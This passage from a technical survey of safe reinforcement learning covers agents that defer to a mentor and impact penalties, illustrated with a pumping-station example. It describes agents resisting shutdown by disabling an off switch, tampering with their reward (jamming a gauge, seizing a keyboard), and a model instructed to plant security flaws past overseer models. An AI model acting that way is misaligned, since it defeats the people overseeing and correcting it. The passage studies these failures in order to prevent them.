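Cohen and colleagues follow their theorem about destructive curiosity with an agent that does not explore by itself. They call it Mentee. It has beliefs about every computable environment and about the mentor's policy. Usually it takes the action with the highest expected reward, and when it wants to explore, it lets the mentor act. It is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more, where the information gained from a stretch of history h′ after history h is

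Σ w(ν, π | h h′) · log( w(ν, π | h h′) / w(ν, π | h) ).

The sum runs over all pairs of an environment ν and a mentor policy π, and w is the probability the agent assigns to each pair. If the effective horizon stays bounded, Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment where some mistakes were permanent, Mentee outperformed both its weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

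The mentor need not be an expert, but people must trust her not to cause the harm they fear. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. Even a perfectly trustworthy mentor makes only exploration safe. If Mentee thinks case A is nine times as likely as case B, draining has the higher expected reward, so Mentee drains the wetland whenever it acts on its own. Watching the engineer does not help Mentee tell the two cases apart, because she never drains the wetland.

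Another approach is to let the mentor veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better than their own agent if the mentor can recognise the danger, since it interferes less with the agent, but they doubt that she always can. For example, she might never use a dangerous sequence of forty valve settings, simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet see nothing wrong when an agent proposes it. An agent restricted to what she does is safe even from dangers she has never thought of.

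### Planning for the worst case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keep the mentor and also change how the agent plans when it acts by itself. The agent starts with a prior weight for each of countably many world-models and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then lists the models from the most to the least probable until their total probability exceeds a number β, and follows the policy with the highest value in the worst of the listed models:

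π^β = the policy π that maximises min V^π(h, ν) over the listed models ν.

Suppose again that the agent assigns probability 0.9 to case A and 0.1 to case B. With β = 0.8, the list contains only case A, and the agent drains the wetland. With β = 0.95, the list contains both cases. In the worst case, draining is then worth 0.1 and leaving the wetland alone is worth 0.5, so the agent leaves it alone.

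To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers if the value of letting that mentor act in that world exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan by more than a random positive number, for example one between 0 and 2. It also defers if that worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. They assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the models, and that the true rewards never fall below some positive number.

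Like asymptotic optimality, these results concern only the limit and do not account for the lasting effects of past errors. A separate theorem provides protection against irreversible harm.

### Why the agent respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter call it the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. An event E is a set of histories that end with an action, and it happens on the step when the history so far, including the action just taken, is in the set. "The agent opens the drain" is an event of this kind. Let w(μ) be the prior weight of the true environment μ. The theorem gives a constant c_E > 0 such that, with a probability of at least

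1 − (1 − β) / ( c_E · w(μ) ),

the agent never makes E happen for the first time by an action of its own, however long it runs. Either E never happens, or the mentor chooses the action that first brings it about.

The proof has seven steps.

1. Let μ_E be a world-model that makes the same predictions as the true environment until E happens, and from then on predicts a reward of 0 forever.
2. The agent's class consists of all models that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. If checking for E is cheap enough, μ_E is in the class too. Its prior weight is positive, and c_E is that weight divided by w(μ).
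3. As long as E has not happened, μ and μ_E predict the same observations and rewards, so no evidence can favour one over the other. The weight of μ_E stays at c_E times the weight of μ.
4. The true model is unlikely ever to lose much weight. In the true environment, the expected value of one divided by its weight never rises. Doob's inequality then implies that the weight ever falls to w(μ)/c or lower with a probability of at most 1/c.
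5. The models left off the list have a total weight below 1 − β, so any model with a greater weight than that is on it. Hence μ_E is on the list as long as the weight of μ is above (1 − β)/c_E.
6. While μ_E is on the list, any plan that begins by causing E has a worst-case value of 0. If some other plan is worth more, the agent prefers it. If none is, then Y = 0 and the agent defers.
7. So the agent can cause E only if the weight of μ has fallen to (1 − β)/c_E. By step 4, the probability of that is at most (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)).

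Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 0.01 and c_E = 0.001. To limit the chance of failure to 5%, designers need 1 − β = 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0000005. The agent must then take into account almost everything it considers possible. Designers can make the true environment's weight much larger by letting the mentor choose all the actions for a while, because the agent's beliefs after that period serve as its new prior. With a weight of 0.5, 1 − β can be fifty times as large.

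The proof never uses E's actual effect on reward, so the bound is the same in cases A, B and C, and even an agent that is almost sure draining would raise its reward leaves the wetland alone. Nobody has to tell the agent which events are harmful. If the weight of the true model stays high enough to protect against one event, it also protects against every other event with the same or a larger c_E. In the example, a single 5% risk covers all events with c_E of at least 0.001. These events can lead to at most 100,000 different models, since each model has a prior weight of at least 0.00001 and the weights add up to 1.

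The guarantee is weaker for more complicated events. Suppose the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its program. An event that takes ten bits to specify, on top of what the true model already contains, has a c_E of about 0.001, and one that takes twenty bits has a c_E of about 0.000001. With the same β, the bound for the second event is 50, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

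### What precedent leaves out

The theorem covers only the first occurrence of an event. If the engineer once drains a wetland in an emergency, μ_E predicts a reward of 0 from then on, and the next positive reward refutes it. Draining a second wetland counts as a new event, but describing it takes more bits, so its c_E is smaller. The theorem gives the least protection against harms the mentor causes routinely, such as releasing slightly polluted water every week.

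The agent is equally reluctant to be the first to do something good. Suppose the dam above the wetland will fail tonight unless someone repairs it, and nobody has ever repaired it. The agent's list includes one model in which reward stops once the wetland is gone, and another in which reward stops as soon as the agent repairs the dam. Under the worst model for each action, repairing is worth 0 and doing nothing is worth today's reward of 0.5, or 0.005 with γ = 0.99. The agent therefore does nothing unless it asks the engineer. If it expects 0.5 a day when she makes the repair, it asks only when Z is below 0.495, which happens about one time in four if Z is uniform between 0 and 2.

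If the agent does not ask, the wetland is dry the next morning. The theorem still holds, because it limits only what the agent causes, not what it allows. Let E be the event that the record shows a dry wetland. On that morning E happens whatever the agent does, so every action has a worst-case value of 0 and the agent lets the engineer choose.

An agent can also bring a harm close to happening and leave the mentor to complete it. In an example by Cohen and Hutter, choosing heads gives a reward of 1 and choosing tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Let E be the event that an outside observer becomes 99% sure that the choices favour heads. If the mentor makes all the choices, E has only a small chance of happening. With the agent, E is certain to happen for any β. But if checking E takes little enough computation,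 the theorem implies that, with β close to 1, the mentor will probably make the choice that completes it. At the station, the agent could lower the water to the lowest level the fish can survive and then hand over to the engineer, whose usual pumping would kill them.

The agent also needs far too much computation to run unless its class of models is very simple. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates it by looking ahead through every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards within the effective horizon. With only two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, there are more than 10⁴¹⁴ sequences. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations needing less computation will keep the same properties, but the theorem does not cover them.

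### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that only has to judge how similar its present state is to earlier ones, instead of reasoning about whole world-models. "Catastrophe" covers any irreparable harm. Let g_t(s, a) be the probability that action *a* in state *s* at step *t* avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The product of these probabilities over all steps is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and the agent's regret compares this product with what the mentor's actions would achieve. The agent never observes g_t, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

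The mentor's example is useful in a new state only if it carries over from similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalization*. If π^m is the mentor's policy, then for any two states *s* and *s′*,

| g_t(s, π^m(s)) − g_t(s, π^m(s′)) | ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

The left side is the difference in safety, in state *s*, between the mentor's action for *s* and her action for *s′*. The right side is a constant L times the distance between the two states. The distance has to reflect what matters for safety. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly for spots larger than 3 mm on an X-ray, spots of 3 and 3.1 mm would not be similar states, even though their sizes are close.

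Even with this assumption, the 2024 paper proves that in the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. This worst case requires a mentor whose policy is hard to predict. If her policy comes from a known class that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting, where catastrophes don't exist, the agent's regret and its rate of asking both go to zero.

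The current version of the theory, by Plaut and colleagues (2025), turns any such learning algorithm into a cautious one. At each step, the learning algorithm predicts the mentor's action. If the agent has already seen the mentor take this action in a state within ε of the current one, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor says, and remembers the answer. It also occasionally asks at random, to give the learning algorithm more to learn from.

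When the prediction is wrong but the agent acts on it, the mentor has taken the same action in a state at most ε away. By local generalization, the mistake adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe. If the algorithm makes at most R mistakes on average, the total added risk is at most LεR. A small ε makes each mistake less dangerous but forces the agent to ask more often. Over T steps, with states described by *n* numbers, Plaut and colleagues choose ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). Apart from factors that do not depend on T and a logarithm, the bounds are

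added risk of catastrophe: T^(−1/(2n+2)),

number of questions: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The total risk, not only the risk per step, goes to zero as the period gets longer. But the number of questions rises steeply with the dimension *n*. The table omits constant factors, some of which also grow with *n*.

| Dimension *n* | Questions in 1,000,000 steps | Share of steps | Steps needed for a share of 10% |
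|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,600 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 316,000 | 32% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

Plaut and colleagues call the bounds only barely sublinear for large *n*. They suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start so that its questions don't have to cover the whole state space. The agent also has to compute distances between states perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation. They call this a major open problem.

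### One run for every kind of harm

The agent never observes g_t, the measure of catastrophe, so its behaviour can't depend on it. Plaut and colleagues conclude that a single run satisfies the bounds for every g_t that meets the local generalization assumption, even if the worst one is chosen after the run ends.

Harm to people can be one of these measures. Let g_t(s, a) be the probability that action *a* in state *s* does people no lasting damage. If this probability depends only on the action and what the agent's state records, and if it changes gradually with distance, then the agent puts people at little more risk than the mentor would in the same states. Nobody has to define the damage beforehand, and the argument doesn't use the agent's reward. At the pumping station, the protection is stronger than the bound. If the engineer never drains the wetland, the agent has no earlier example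 of draining in any state, so it asks whenever the algorithm predicts draining and never drains the wetland by itself.

Plaut and colleagues also use the freedom to choose g_t to bound the agent's regret in total reward. They let g_t be the probability of moving into some set of states. The bound holds for every such set, so the agent's states stay close to the ones the mentor would have visited. The regret in total reward over T steps is then at most T + 1 times the regret in the risk of catastrophe, which makes it sublinear. The algorithm does not observe rewards either, so the result holds for any reward function of the state and action, including the value people get from the wetland. This closes the gap that regret against a mentor otherwise leaves, because an agent that drained the wetland early would have high regret in that value, however much reward it earned itself.

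However, these guarantees don't ensure that the agent will do better than the mentor. In case A, if the mentor is an engineer who never drains, the agent gives up 0.1 reward a day forever.

Local generalization also fails when the mentor acts on something that the state doesn't record. Suppose the engineer drains a disused pond after telephoning the neighbours to check that nobody fishes there, but the agent's state records only the pond's size and water level. When the agent comes to a similar pond that people do fish in, it follows the engineer's example and drains it without the phone call the engineer would have made.

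### Harm that the agent understands

Asking for help is an obvious remedy when an agent does harm out of ignorance. It is less obviously a remedy when the agent knows what draining the wetland does to the fishermen and would gain by it. Mentee offers no protection in that case, because whenever it isn't exploring, it does whatever it expects to bring the most reward. The other three agents can still leave the wetland alone, because their restraint doesn't depend on whether they understand the harm.

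Tampering with the reward is a difficult case for Kosoy's agent. Suppose the agent can jam a gauge so that its reward reads 1 forever. By that reading, jamming is the best action available, and a sane advisor would have to do it sometimes. Designers can avoid this by treating the jammed state as one that gives a reward of 0 and has no way out. Jamming is then a trap, and an engineer who never touches the gauge can be a sane advisor. But this works only if the designers recognise the jammed state as corrupt and give it a reward of 0, or if the agent's hypotheses include one in which that state gives a reward of 0. Otherwise the agent's best hypothesis may be one in which jamming is rewarded and the advisor sometimes does it.

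Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent would resist tampering. Suppose the agent considers two models of its reward, one in which the reward is the number someone types at a keyboard and one in which it is how satisfied the operators are. Seizing the keyboard would earn reward under the first model but not the second, so its worst-case value is low. Cohen and Hutter add that the argument that an agent would tamper deserves to be taken more seriously than their reply to it. One weakness of the reply is that an accident can produce evidence against the second model. If an operator once mistypes a number and the reward matches what was typed, the second model loses most of its weight, and the case that the agent won't seize the keyboard then rests on the precedent theorem.

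That theorem holds even if the agent understands nearly everything about the world, because no observation before the event can refute μ_E. The protection depends on the agent never ruling out a false model. A better prior makes this harder to arrange, because it would give very little weight to worlds where reward stops for no physical reason. If c_E were 10⁻¹² and the true model already had nearly all the weight, limiting the risk to 5% would require 1 − β to be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

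The agents also differ in how they handle harm caused by several steps that each look harmless. Suppose opening either of two valves is routine, but opening both drains the wetland. Cohen and Hutter let an event depend on the whole history, so "both valves are open" can be an event. Kosoy's agent and the agent of Plaut and colleagues judge one state and action at a time. Both are safe if the state records that the first valve is open, because the engineer would not open the second one in that state. Otherwise, opening the second valve looks routine. Designers can add a log of past actions to the state, but then the agent has more to learn. By the formula used in the table, adding the last ten valve settings to a state of two numbers means the agent of Plaut and colleagues asks for help on about 59% of its first million steps, up from 10%.

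### Copying the mentor without asking

A simpler design would train a model to predict the mentor's actions and penalise the agent for departing from its predictions. Cohen and Hutter expect that an agent trained purely to imitate would mostly act as the mentor does, though perhaps without as strong a safety guarantee as theirs. They prefer pessimism because their agent could do much better than its mentor. They argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent should be able to exploit any pattern in its observations that is at least 99% likely to be real, and they think people very often miss such patterns. They also prove that, as β approaches 1, the probability that their agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to zero, provided a program can identify those actions with little enough computation.

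A penalty based on a prediction gives no such assurance, because a prediction learned from finite data hardly ever gives an action zero probability. Suppose the model has watched the engineer for 1,000 days, on all of which she left the wetland alone. A standard rule for estimating probabilities from counts, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary observation of each of the two actions. This makes the probability that she drains the wetland tomorrow 1/1,002. Let the agent's penalty for an action it takes with certainty be

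λ · ln( 1 / predicted probability of the action ),

where λ sets how strict the penalty is. Against the real engineer, who never drains, the penalty for draining would be infinite. Against the prediction it is 6.9λ, and the agent pays it once. In case A, draining on the first day of 10,000 earns the agent an extra 1,000, so λ has to be above 145 to prevent it.

With a penalty this strict, the agent can hardly improve on the mentor. In the example with heads and tails, always choosing heads earns an extra 0.25 a day, but with λ = 145 the penalty is about 100 a day, because the mentor chooses heads only half the time.

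The penalty is weakest in unfamiliar situations. If the model learns separately for each kind of situation and has seen the engineer in three storms, it assigns a probability of 1/5 to her draining the wetland in the next storm, and the penalty falls to 1.6λ. In a kind of situation it has never seen, it assigns 1/2 and the penalty is 0.7λ, a tenth of what it was on an ordinary day. An agent that wants to drain the wetland can wait for an unusual day or, if it is able to, cause one.

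Designers could base the penalty on the lowest probability that any likely model of the engineer assigns to an action, instead of the average over those models. If one likely model is an engineer who never drains, the penalty for draining is again infinite. This is close to Kosoy's check, in which a single remaining hypothesis is enough to stop an action. But in an unfamiliar situation, almost every action is ruled out by some likely model, so the agent has to ask or do nothing. An agent that does not ask loses either the protection or most of its ability to act.

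## Penalties for side effects and lost options

A mentor protects the wetland only as long as the agent follows her example or keeps asking her. An *impact penalty* requires neither a mentor nor a list of harms. Designers subtract from the agent's reward an amount that grows with how much its action changes the world, or with how much it reduces what the agent could still achieve. Draining the wetland lowers the agent's reward because it removes some possibilities, even if the designers never thought of the fishermen.

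Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where s_{t+1} is the state after the action, s′_{t+1} is the *baseline* state that serves for comparison, *d* measures how far apart the two are, and β is the weight of the penalty. The weight lets the agent make changes that its task requires. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, and a large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. An agent that breaks a vase to save a few steps across a room gains too little to outweigh it. A strict ban on irreversible actions would forbid the omelette however much it was worth.

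The difficult part is choosing *d*. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews an early proposal in which the agent predicts billions of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and is penalised for changing them. Someone still has to decide which facts matter. If *d* measured the mass the agent displaces, a tiny disturbance to the Earth's orbit that grew over a billion years would count for more than killing everyone. Later measures are based on what remains achievable.

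### Measuring lost possibilities

Let N be the number of steps a policy needs to get from state *x* to state *y*. The *reachability* of *y* from *x* is

R(x; y) = the highest value of E[γ^N] that any policy achieves.

It is 1 if the agent is already in *y* and 0 if it can never get there. The simplest measure is the *unreachability* of the baseline state,

d = 1 − R(s; s′).

Any step that cuts off the baseline for good gives the maximum of 1, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. If the task itself requires an irreversible step, the agent then has no reason to avoid others. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose *relative reachability*, the average loss of reachability over all states *x* of the world:

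d = (1 / number of states) · Σ max{ 0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x) }.

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of *auxiliary* reward functions R₁, …, R_n, which it does not pursue. The penalty for action *a* depends on how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue them, compared with doing nothing (written ∅):

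penalty(s, a) = Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |.

Here Q_i is the Q* of the auxiliary reward R_i. The agent maximises R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s), where scale(s) is the sum of Q_i(s, ∅) over all i. The penalty is there because designers often discover later that they wrote the wrong reward, and correcting it is useless if the agent has already made the right goal unattainable. An action that keeps many arbitrary goals attainable will often keep the right one attainable too. Krakovna and colleagues average over the auxiliary goals instead of dividing by the scale.

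The *future-tasks* method, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, introduce, pays a bonus instead of charging a penalty. It treats the present task as the first of two, where the second is unknown and starts from whatever state the agent leaves behind. Each possible second task is to reach some state *i*, and F(i) is its probability. The bonus in state *s* is

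β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · E[ γ^{N_i(s)} ],

where N_i(s) is the number of steps to reach *i* from *s*, and D(s) is 1 in a final state and 1 − γ otherwise. An agent that has broken the vase collects no bonus for a future task of putting flowers in it.

These measures extend the idea of a trap, since each term of the attainable-utility penalty tests for a trap under a different reward function. As γ approaches 1, (1 − γ)| Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) | approaches the size of the difference in long-run value Q⁰ between the action and doing nothing under goal *i*. If doing nothing is safe for all the goals, a loss under goal *i* means that the action enters a trap in Kosoy's sense for that goal. The penalty sums these losses over the auxiliary goals, but it also counts gains and, for γ below 1, temporary losses.

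### Draining the wetland in case A

In case A, draining raises the agent's reward from 0.5 to 0.6 a day. The formulas here use discounted totals without the factor 1 − γ used earlier. With γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 a day is therefore worth 100, and draining gains the agent 0.1 × 100 = 10.

Suppose one of ten auxiliary goals gives a reward of 1 for each day the wetland is intact, and the other nine do not depend on the wetland. Draining it lowers the attainable reward for that goal from 100 to 0. The average loss over the ten goals is 10, so the penalty is 10λ, and the agent does not drain the wetland if λ is above 1. This threshold is the same for any γ, because a longer horizon raises the gain and the penalty by the same factor.

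The table gives the corresponding figures for all four measures. For the reachability measures and the future-tasks bonus, the world has only two states, intact and drained, and the two possible future tasks are equally likely. In the baseline, the agent does nothing.

| Measure | Loss from draining | Weight above which the agent spares the wetland |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 1 | 10 |
| Relative reachability | 0.5 | 20 |
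| Attainable utility, one goal in ten | 10 | 1 |
| Future-tasks bonus, added up over all days | 0.5 | 20 |

The thresholds depend heavily on details unrelated to the fishermen. If only one auxiliary goal in a thousand needs the wetland, λ must exceed 100. With ten goals, λ must also exceed 100 under the scaling that Turner and colleagues use, if each goal is worth 100 when the agent does nothing. The scale is then 1,000, and the penalty for draining the wetland is only 0.1λ.

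If no auxiliary goal involves the wetland, the penalty for draining it is 0, and no value of λ stops the agent. Designers can reduce this risk by drawing goals at random. If each goal assigns one random number between 0 and 1 to an intact wetland and another to a drained one, draining changes a goal's attainable reward by about 17 on average, and λ = 0.6 is enough to stop the agent. But this works only if the agent's description of the world includes the wetland. If the description covers only pumps and pipes, none of the random goals will involve the wetland.

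Relative reachability penalizes an agent less and less for each further piece of damage. Suppose the states of a room differ only in which vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, breaking a second removes another quarter, and breaking the eleventh removes only 1/2,048. Rahaman and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting from the agent's reward β times any rise in their learned measure of irreversibility since the previous step, so each further vase adds about the same penalty as the first. Their penalty also needs no model of what would have happened otherwise. But it applies to every rise, including those that other people cause, so the agent has a reason to stop people from causing them.

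### Experiments in small grids, 2018 to 2020

Researchers first tested these penalties in worlds a few squares wide. The results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of performance, but the tests isolate failures that would be hard to see in a larger world.

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 collection of such tests, includes a box that blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't move it again. A slightly longer route pushes the box sideways, so the agent can still move it but can't restore the exact starting position. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 per move, trained it for 10,000 episodes, and chose the best of eight values of β for each penalty. With the unreachability penalty, the agent always pushed the box into the corner, because both routes received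 the maximum penalty. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it nearly always took the safe route.

Turner and colleagues tested five situations: a crate that the agent could wedge in a corner, a person it could bump into, an off switch it could disable, a vase it was rewarded for rescuing, and a pallet on its way to a person. Reaching the objective earned 1, and a side effect subtracted 2, a deduction the agent never saw. The auxiliary set was 30 random reward functions, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. An agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world behaved well in all five. An ordinary learner without a penalty failed with the crate, the person and the off switch. In further tests with the crate, five random auxiliary functions were enough. They take this as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal goes along with the ability to pursue others, because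 otherwise they would expect to need an enormous number of random functions.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) compared the future-tasks bonus with a bonus for keeping the starting state reachable. The table shows the average number of unwanted acts per episode. In the sushi test, the unwanted act is taking a dish off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. In the coin tests, the agent collects two or three coins and can wedge up to the same number of boxes against walls along the way. "Estimated" means a small neural network approximated the values.

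| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Keeping the start reachable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, estimated, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, estimated, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

With exact values and a baseline, the agent took no unwanted actions in the first four tests, but the exact method ran out of memory with three coins. Turner and others later extended attainable utility preservation to more complex environments.

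In all these tests, the environment was reset after each episode. Turner and colleagues' agents acted at random for their first 4,000 episodes, and each reset undid whatever damage they had caused. A penalty changes the policy the agent ends up with, but not what it does while learning. At the pumping station, a penalty helps only if the agent can predict, before it drains the wetland, which possibilities would be lost.

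Krakovna and colleagues point out in the future-tasks paper that many methods for safe learning, including the intrinsic fear of Lipton and colleagues, help an agent avoid being trapped or damaged. These methods don't discourage the agent from breaking things whose loss leaves its reward unchanged. They therefore have no effect in case C, where an impact penalty still can.

### Overseers' scores in place of auxiliary goals

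Computing Q_i for many auxiliary goals is impractical for an agent built on a language model. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the goals with *overseers*, which are any programs that give an action a score. If q_i(s, a) is the score from overseer *i* and a₀ is a cautious default action, the penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σ | q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀) |.

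The agent chooses the action with the highest U(s, a) − λ_t · Δ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of the action's usefulness. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do, because the penalty Δ reflects only the difference they see between an action and the default.

Instead of fixing the weight in advance, Overman and Bayati adjust it after every step. If ℓ_t is the harm that the step turned out to cause, between 0 and 1, and α is the rate of harm that the designers accept,

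λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η · (ℓ_t − α).

Let λ̄ be a weight high enough that the agent always takes the default. They prove that, whatever situations arise, the average harm over the first *m* steps is at most

α + ( (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / m.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. With 50% probability, a secret instruction told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project. The shortest patch was the default and never contained a planted flaw.

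| Rule for choosing the patch | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty, α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method comes close to its target, but at α = 0.05 the agent solves only a few more problems than the default. The agent lost less performance in a text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, where human annotators have labelled unethical choices. With α = 0.15, the share of steps with avoidable violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent's game reward stayed about the same.

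The adjustment rule is poorly suited to irreversible harm. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, the weight falls by 0.015 after each harmless step and rises by 0.285 after a fully harmful one, so it keeps falling until it reaches zero or a harmful step occurs. If λ̄ = 3 and the weight starts at 0, the guarantee allows as many as 26 harmful steps in the first 300, although one is enough to lose the wetland. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The method also requires someone to observe the harm soon after each step, a requirement that impact penalties were meant to remove.

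The agent in the coding experiment planted flaws because it was told to, so the experiment does not measure accidental side effects either. Overman and Bayati say that it is no substitute for measuring what agents do unprompted.

### What counts as the default

A penalty for change needs something to compare the world with, and each obvious baseline gives the agent a bad incentive somewhere.

If the baseline is the *starting state*, the agent has a reason to stop changes that other people make, which is called *interference*. In the sushi test, agents with this baseline and a relative-reachability or attainable-utility penalty took the dish off the belt, because a state with uneaten sushi was about to become unreachable. At the station, such an agent would keep a valve shut to stop engineers from emptying an old reservoir.

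The future-tasks bonus has the same problem without a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say that an extra reward creates an interference incentive if the default behaviour is not optimal for that reward alone. In their example, the world moves permanently from one state to another unless the agent prevents it. The agent gains by preventing the move unless future tasks that need the new state are at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as tasks that need the old one, which is 100 times as likely when γ = 0.99.

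Their remedy is to run the default behaviour in parallel, in imagination. If s′ is the state it would have led to, the value of future task *i* becomes

E[ γ^{max( N_i(s), N_i(s′) )} ].

The agent gets no credit for reaching a state faster than it could have from s′, or for keeping open a possibility that would have been lost anyway. In a deterministic world it therefore can't earn more of the bonus than the default behaviour would, which removes the incentive to interfere. The comparison is harder when chance plays a part. Suppose a person walks into the room one time in ten and knocks over a vase. The agent should let this happen on those occasions and keep the vase intact on the others, so it has to compare itself with what would have happened on the same occasion. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to implement this comparison outside a simulator.

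An *inaction* baseline, meaning the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, can instead give the agent an incentive to collect a reward and then undo its work, which is called *offsetting*. Suppose the dam above the wetland is failing and the designers give the agent a reward of 50 for repairing it. Without the repair the wetland would have dried out, so the intact wetland now counts as a deviation. With the auxiliary goals used above, the agent is penalized 10λ for every day the wetland survives. It does best to repair the dam, collect the 50 and then break the dam again. In the 2018 experiments, agents that combined this baseline with most of the penalties took a vase off a conveyor belt for a reward and then put it back to be smashed.

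The *stepwise inaction* baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. It penalizes each change once, and breaking the dam again would not reduce the penalty. However, it can miss damage that happens later. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step. Designers therefore have the agent simulate and compare the futures that follow from its action and from doing nothing.

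This removes offsetting even when it would be desirable. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues (2020), an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will blow over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalized for the vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty, so it leaves the door open. They prefer an inaction baseline from the start of the task, with a reward that continues as long as the task's results last, so that the agent doesn't undo them. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for real damage. Some tasks also have no state that marks them as finished, and an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.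 They propose tracing causes instead, so that the agent may undo the means it used, such as the open door, but not the consequences of completing its task.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. An agent driving on a winding road will crash if it does nothing, so with a stepwise baseline it is not penalized for spilling coffee that would have spilled in the crash. Similarly, if a town floods whenever its pumps stop for a day, an agent that opened the gates and flooded the town would get no extra penalty, because flooding is the default. Designers can specify a safer default, such as staying on the road or keeping the pumps at their usual setting, but they then have to know what is safe in each task, which is part of the knowledge the penalty was supposed to replace.

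### The size of the penalty and welcome changes

A designer can start with a very large weight and reduce it until the agent does something useful. This is safe only if useful work becomes worthwhile to the agent before harm does. Suppose the station's agent could also build a new pump hall, which would gain it another 10 and lower two of the ten auxiliary goals by 30 each. The penalty for building is 6λ, so the agent builds if λ is below 1.67. Any λ between 1 and 1.67 gives a new hall and an intact wetland. If the hall instead lowered three goals by 50 each, the penalty would be 15λ and the agent would build only if λ were below 0.67. At any such λ it would also drain the wetland, so no weight would give a new hall and an intact wetland.

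Lindner and colleagues add that a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps may jump from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. They also expect trouble in sensitive environments. For example, moving a robot's arm changes next month's weather, so an agent that could predict this in detail would be penalized for every movement. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over all other disturbances, instead of single courses of events. Ordinary weather would then be about as likely with the movement as without it.

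The size of a change also doesn't show whether it is bad. In one example, an agent running a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It chooses a reaction that releases a small mass of toxic waste over one that releases a larger mass of harmless oxygen. The same agent would pass up a free way of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Auxiliary goals can distinguish good changes from bad ones only if designers choose goals that reflect what people value, which means describing the harm after all.

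### Shutdown and helper agents

Attainable utility preservation penalises increases in the agent's abilities as well as decreases. Turner and colleagues chose this because a penalty for losses alone would not discourage the agent from preventing its own shutdown. If the engineers are about to switch the agent off, it will by default get no reward under almost any goal, so disabling the switch raises its attainable reward for nearly all of them. In their off-switch test, the agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while the agent penalised for changes in both directions left it alone.

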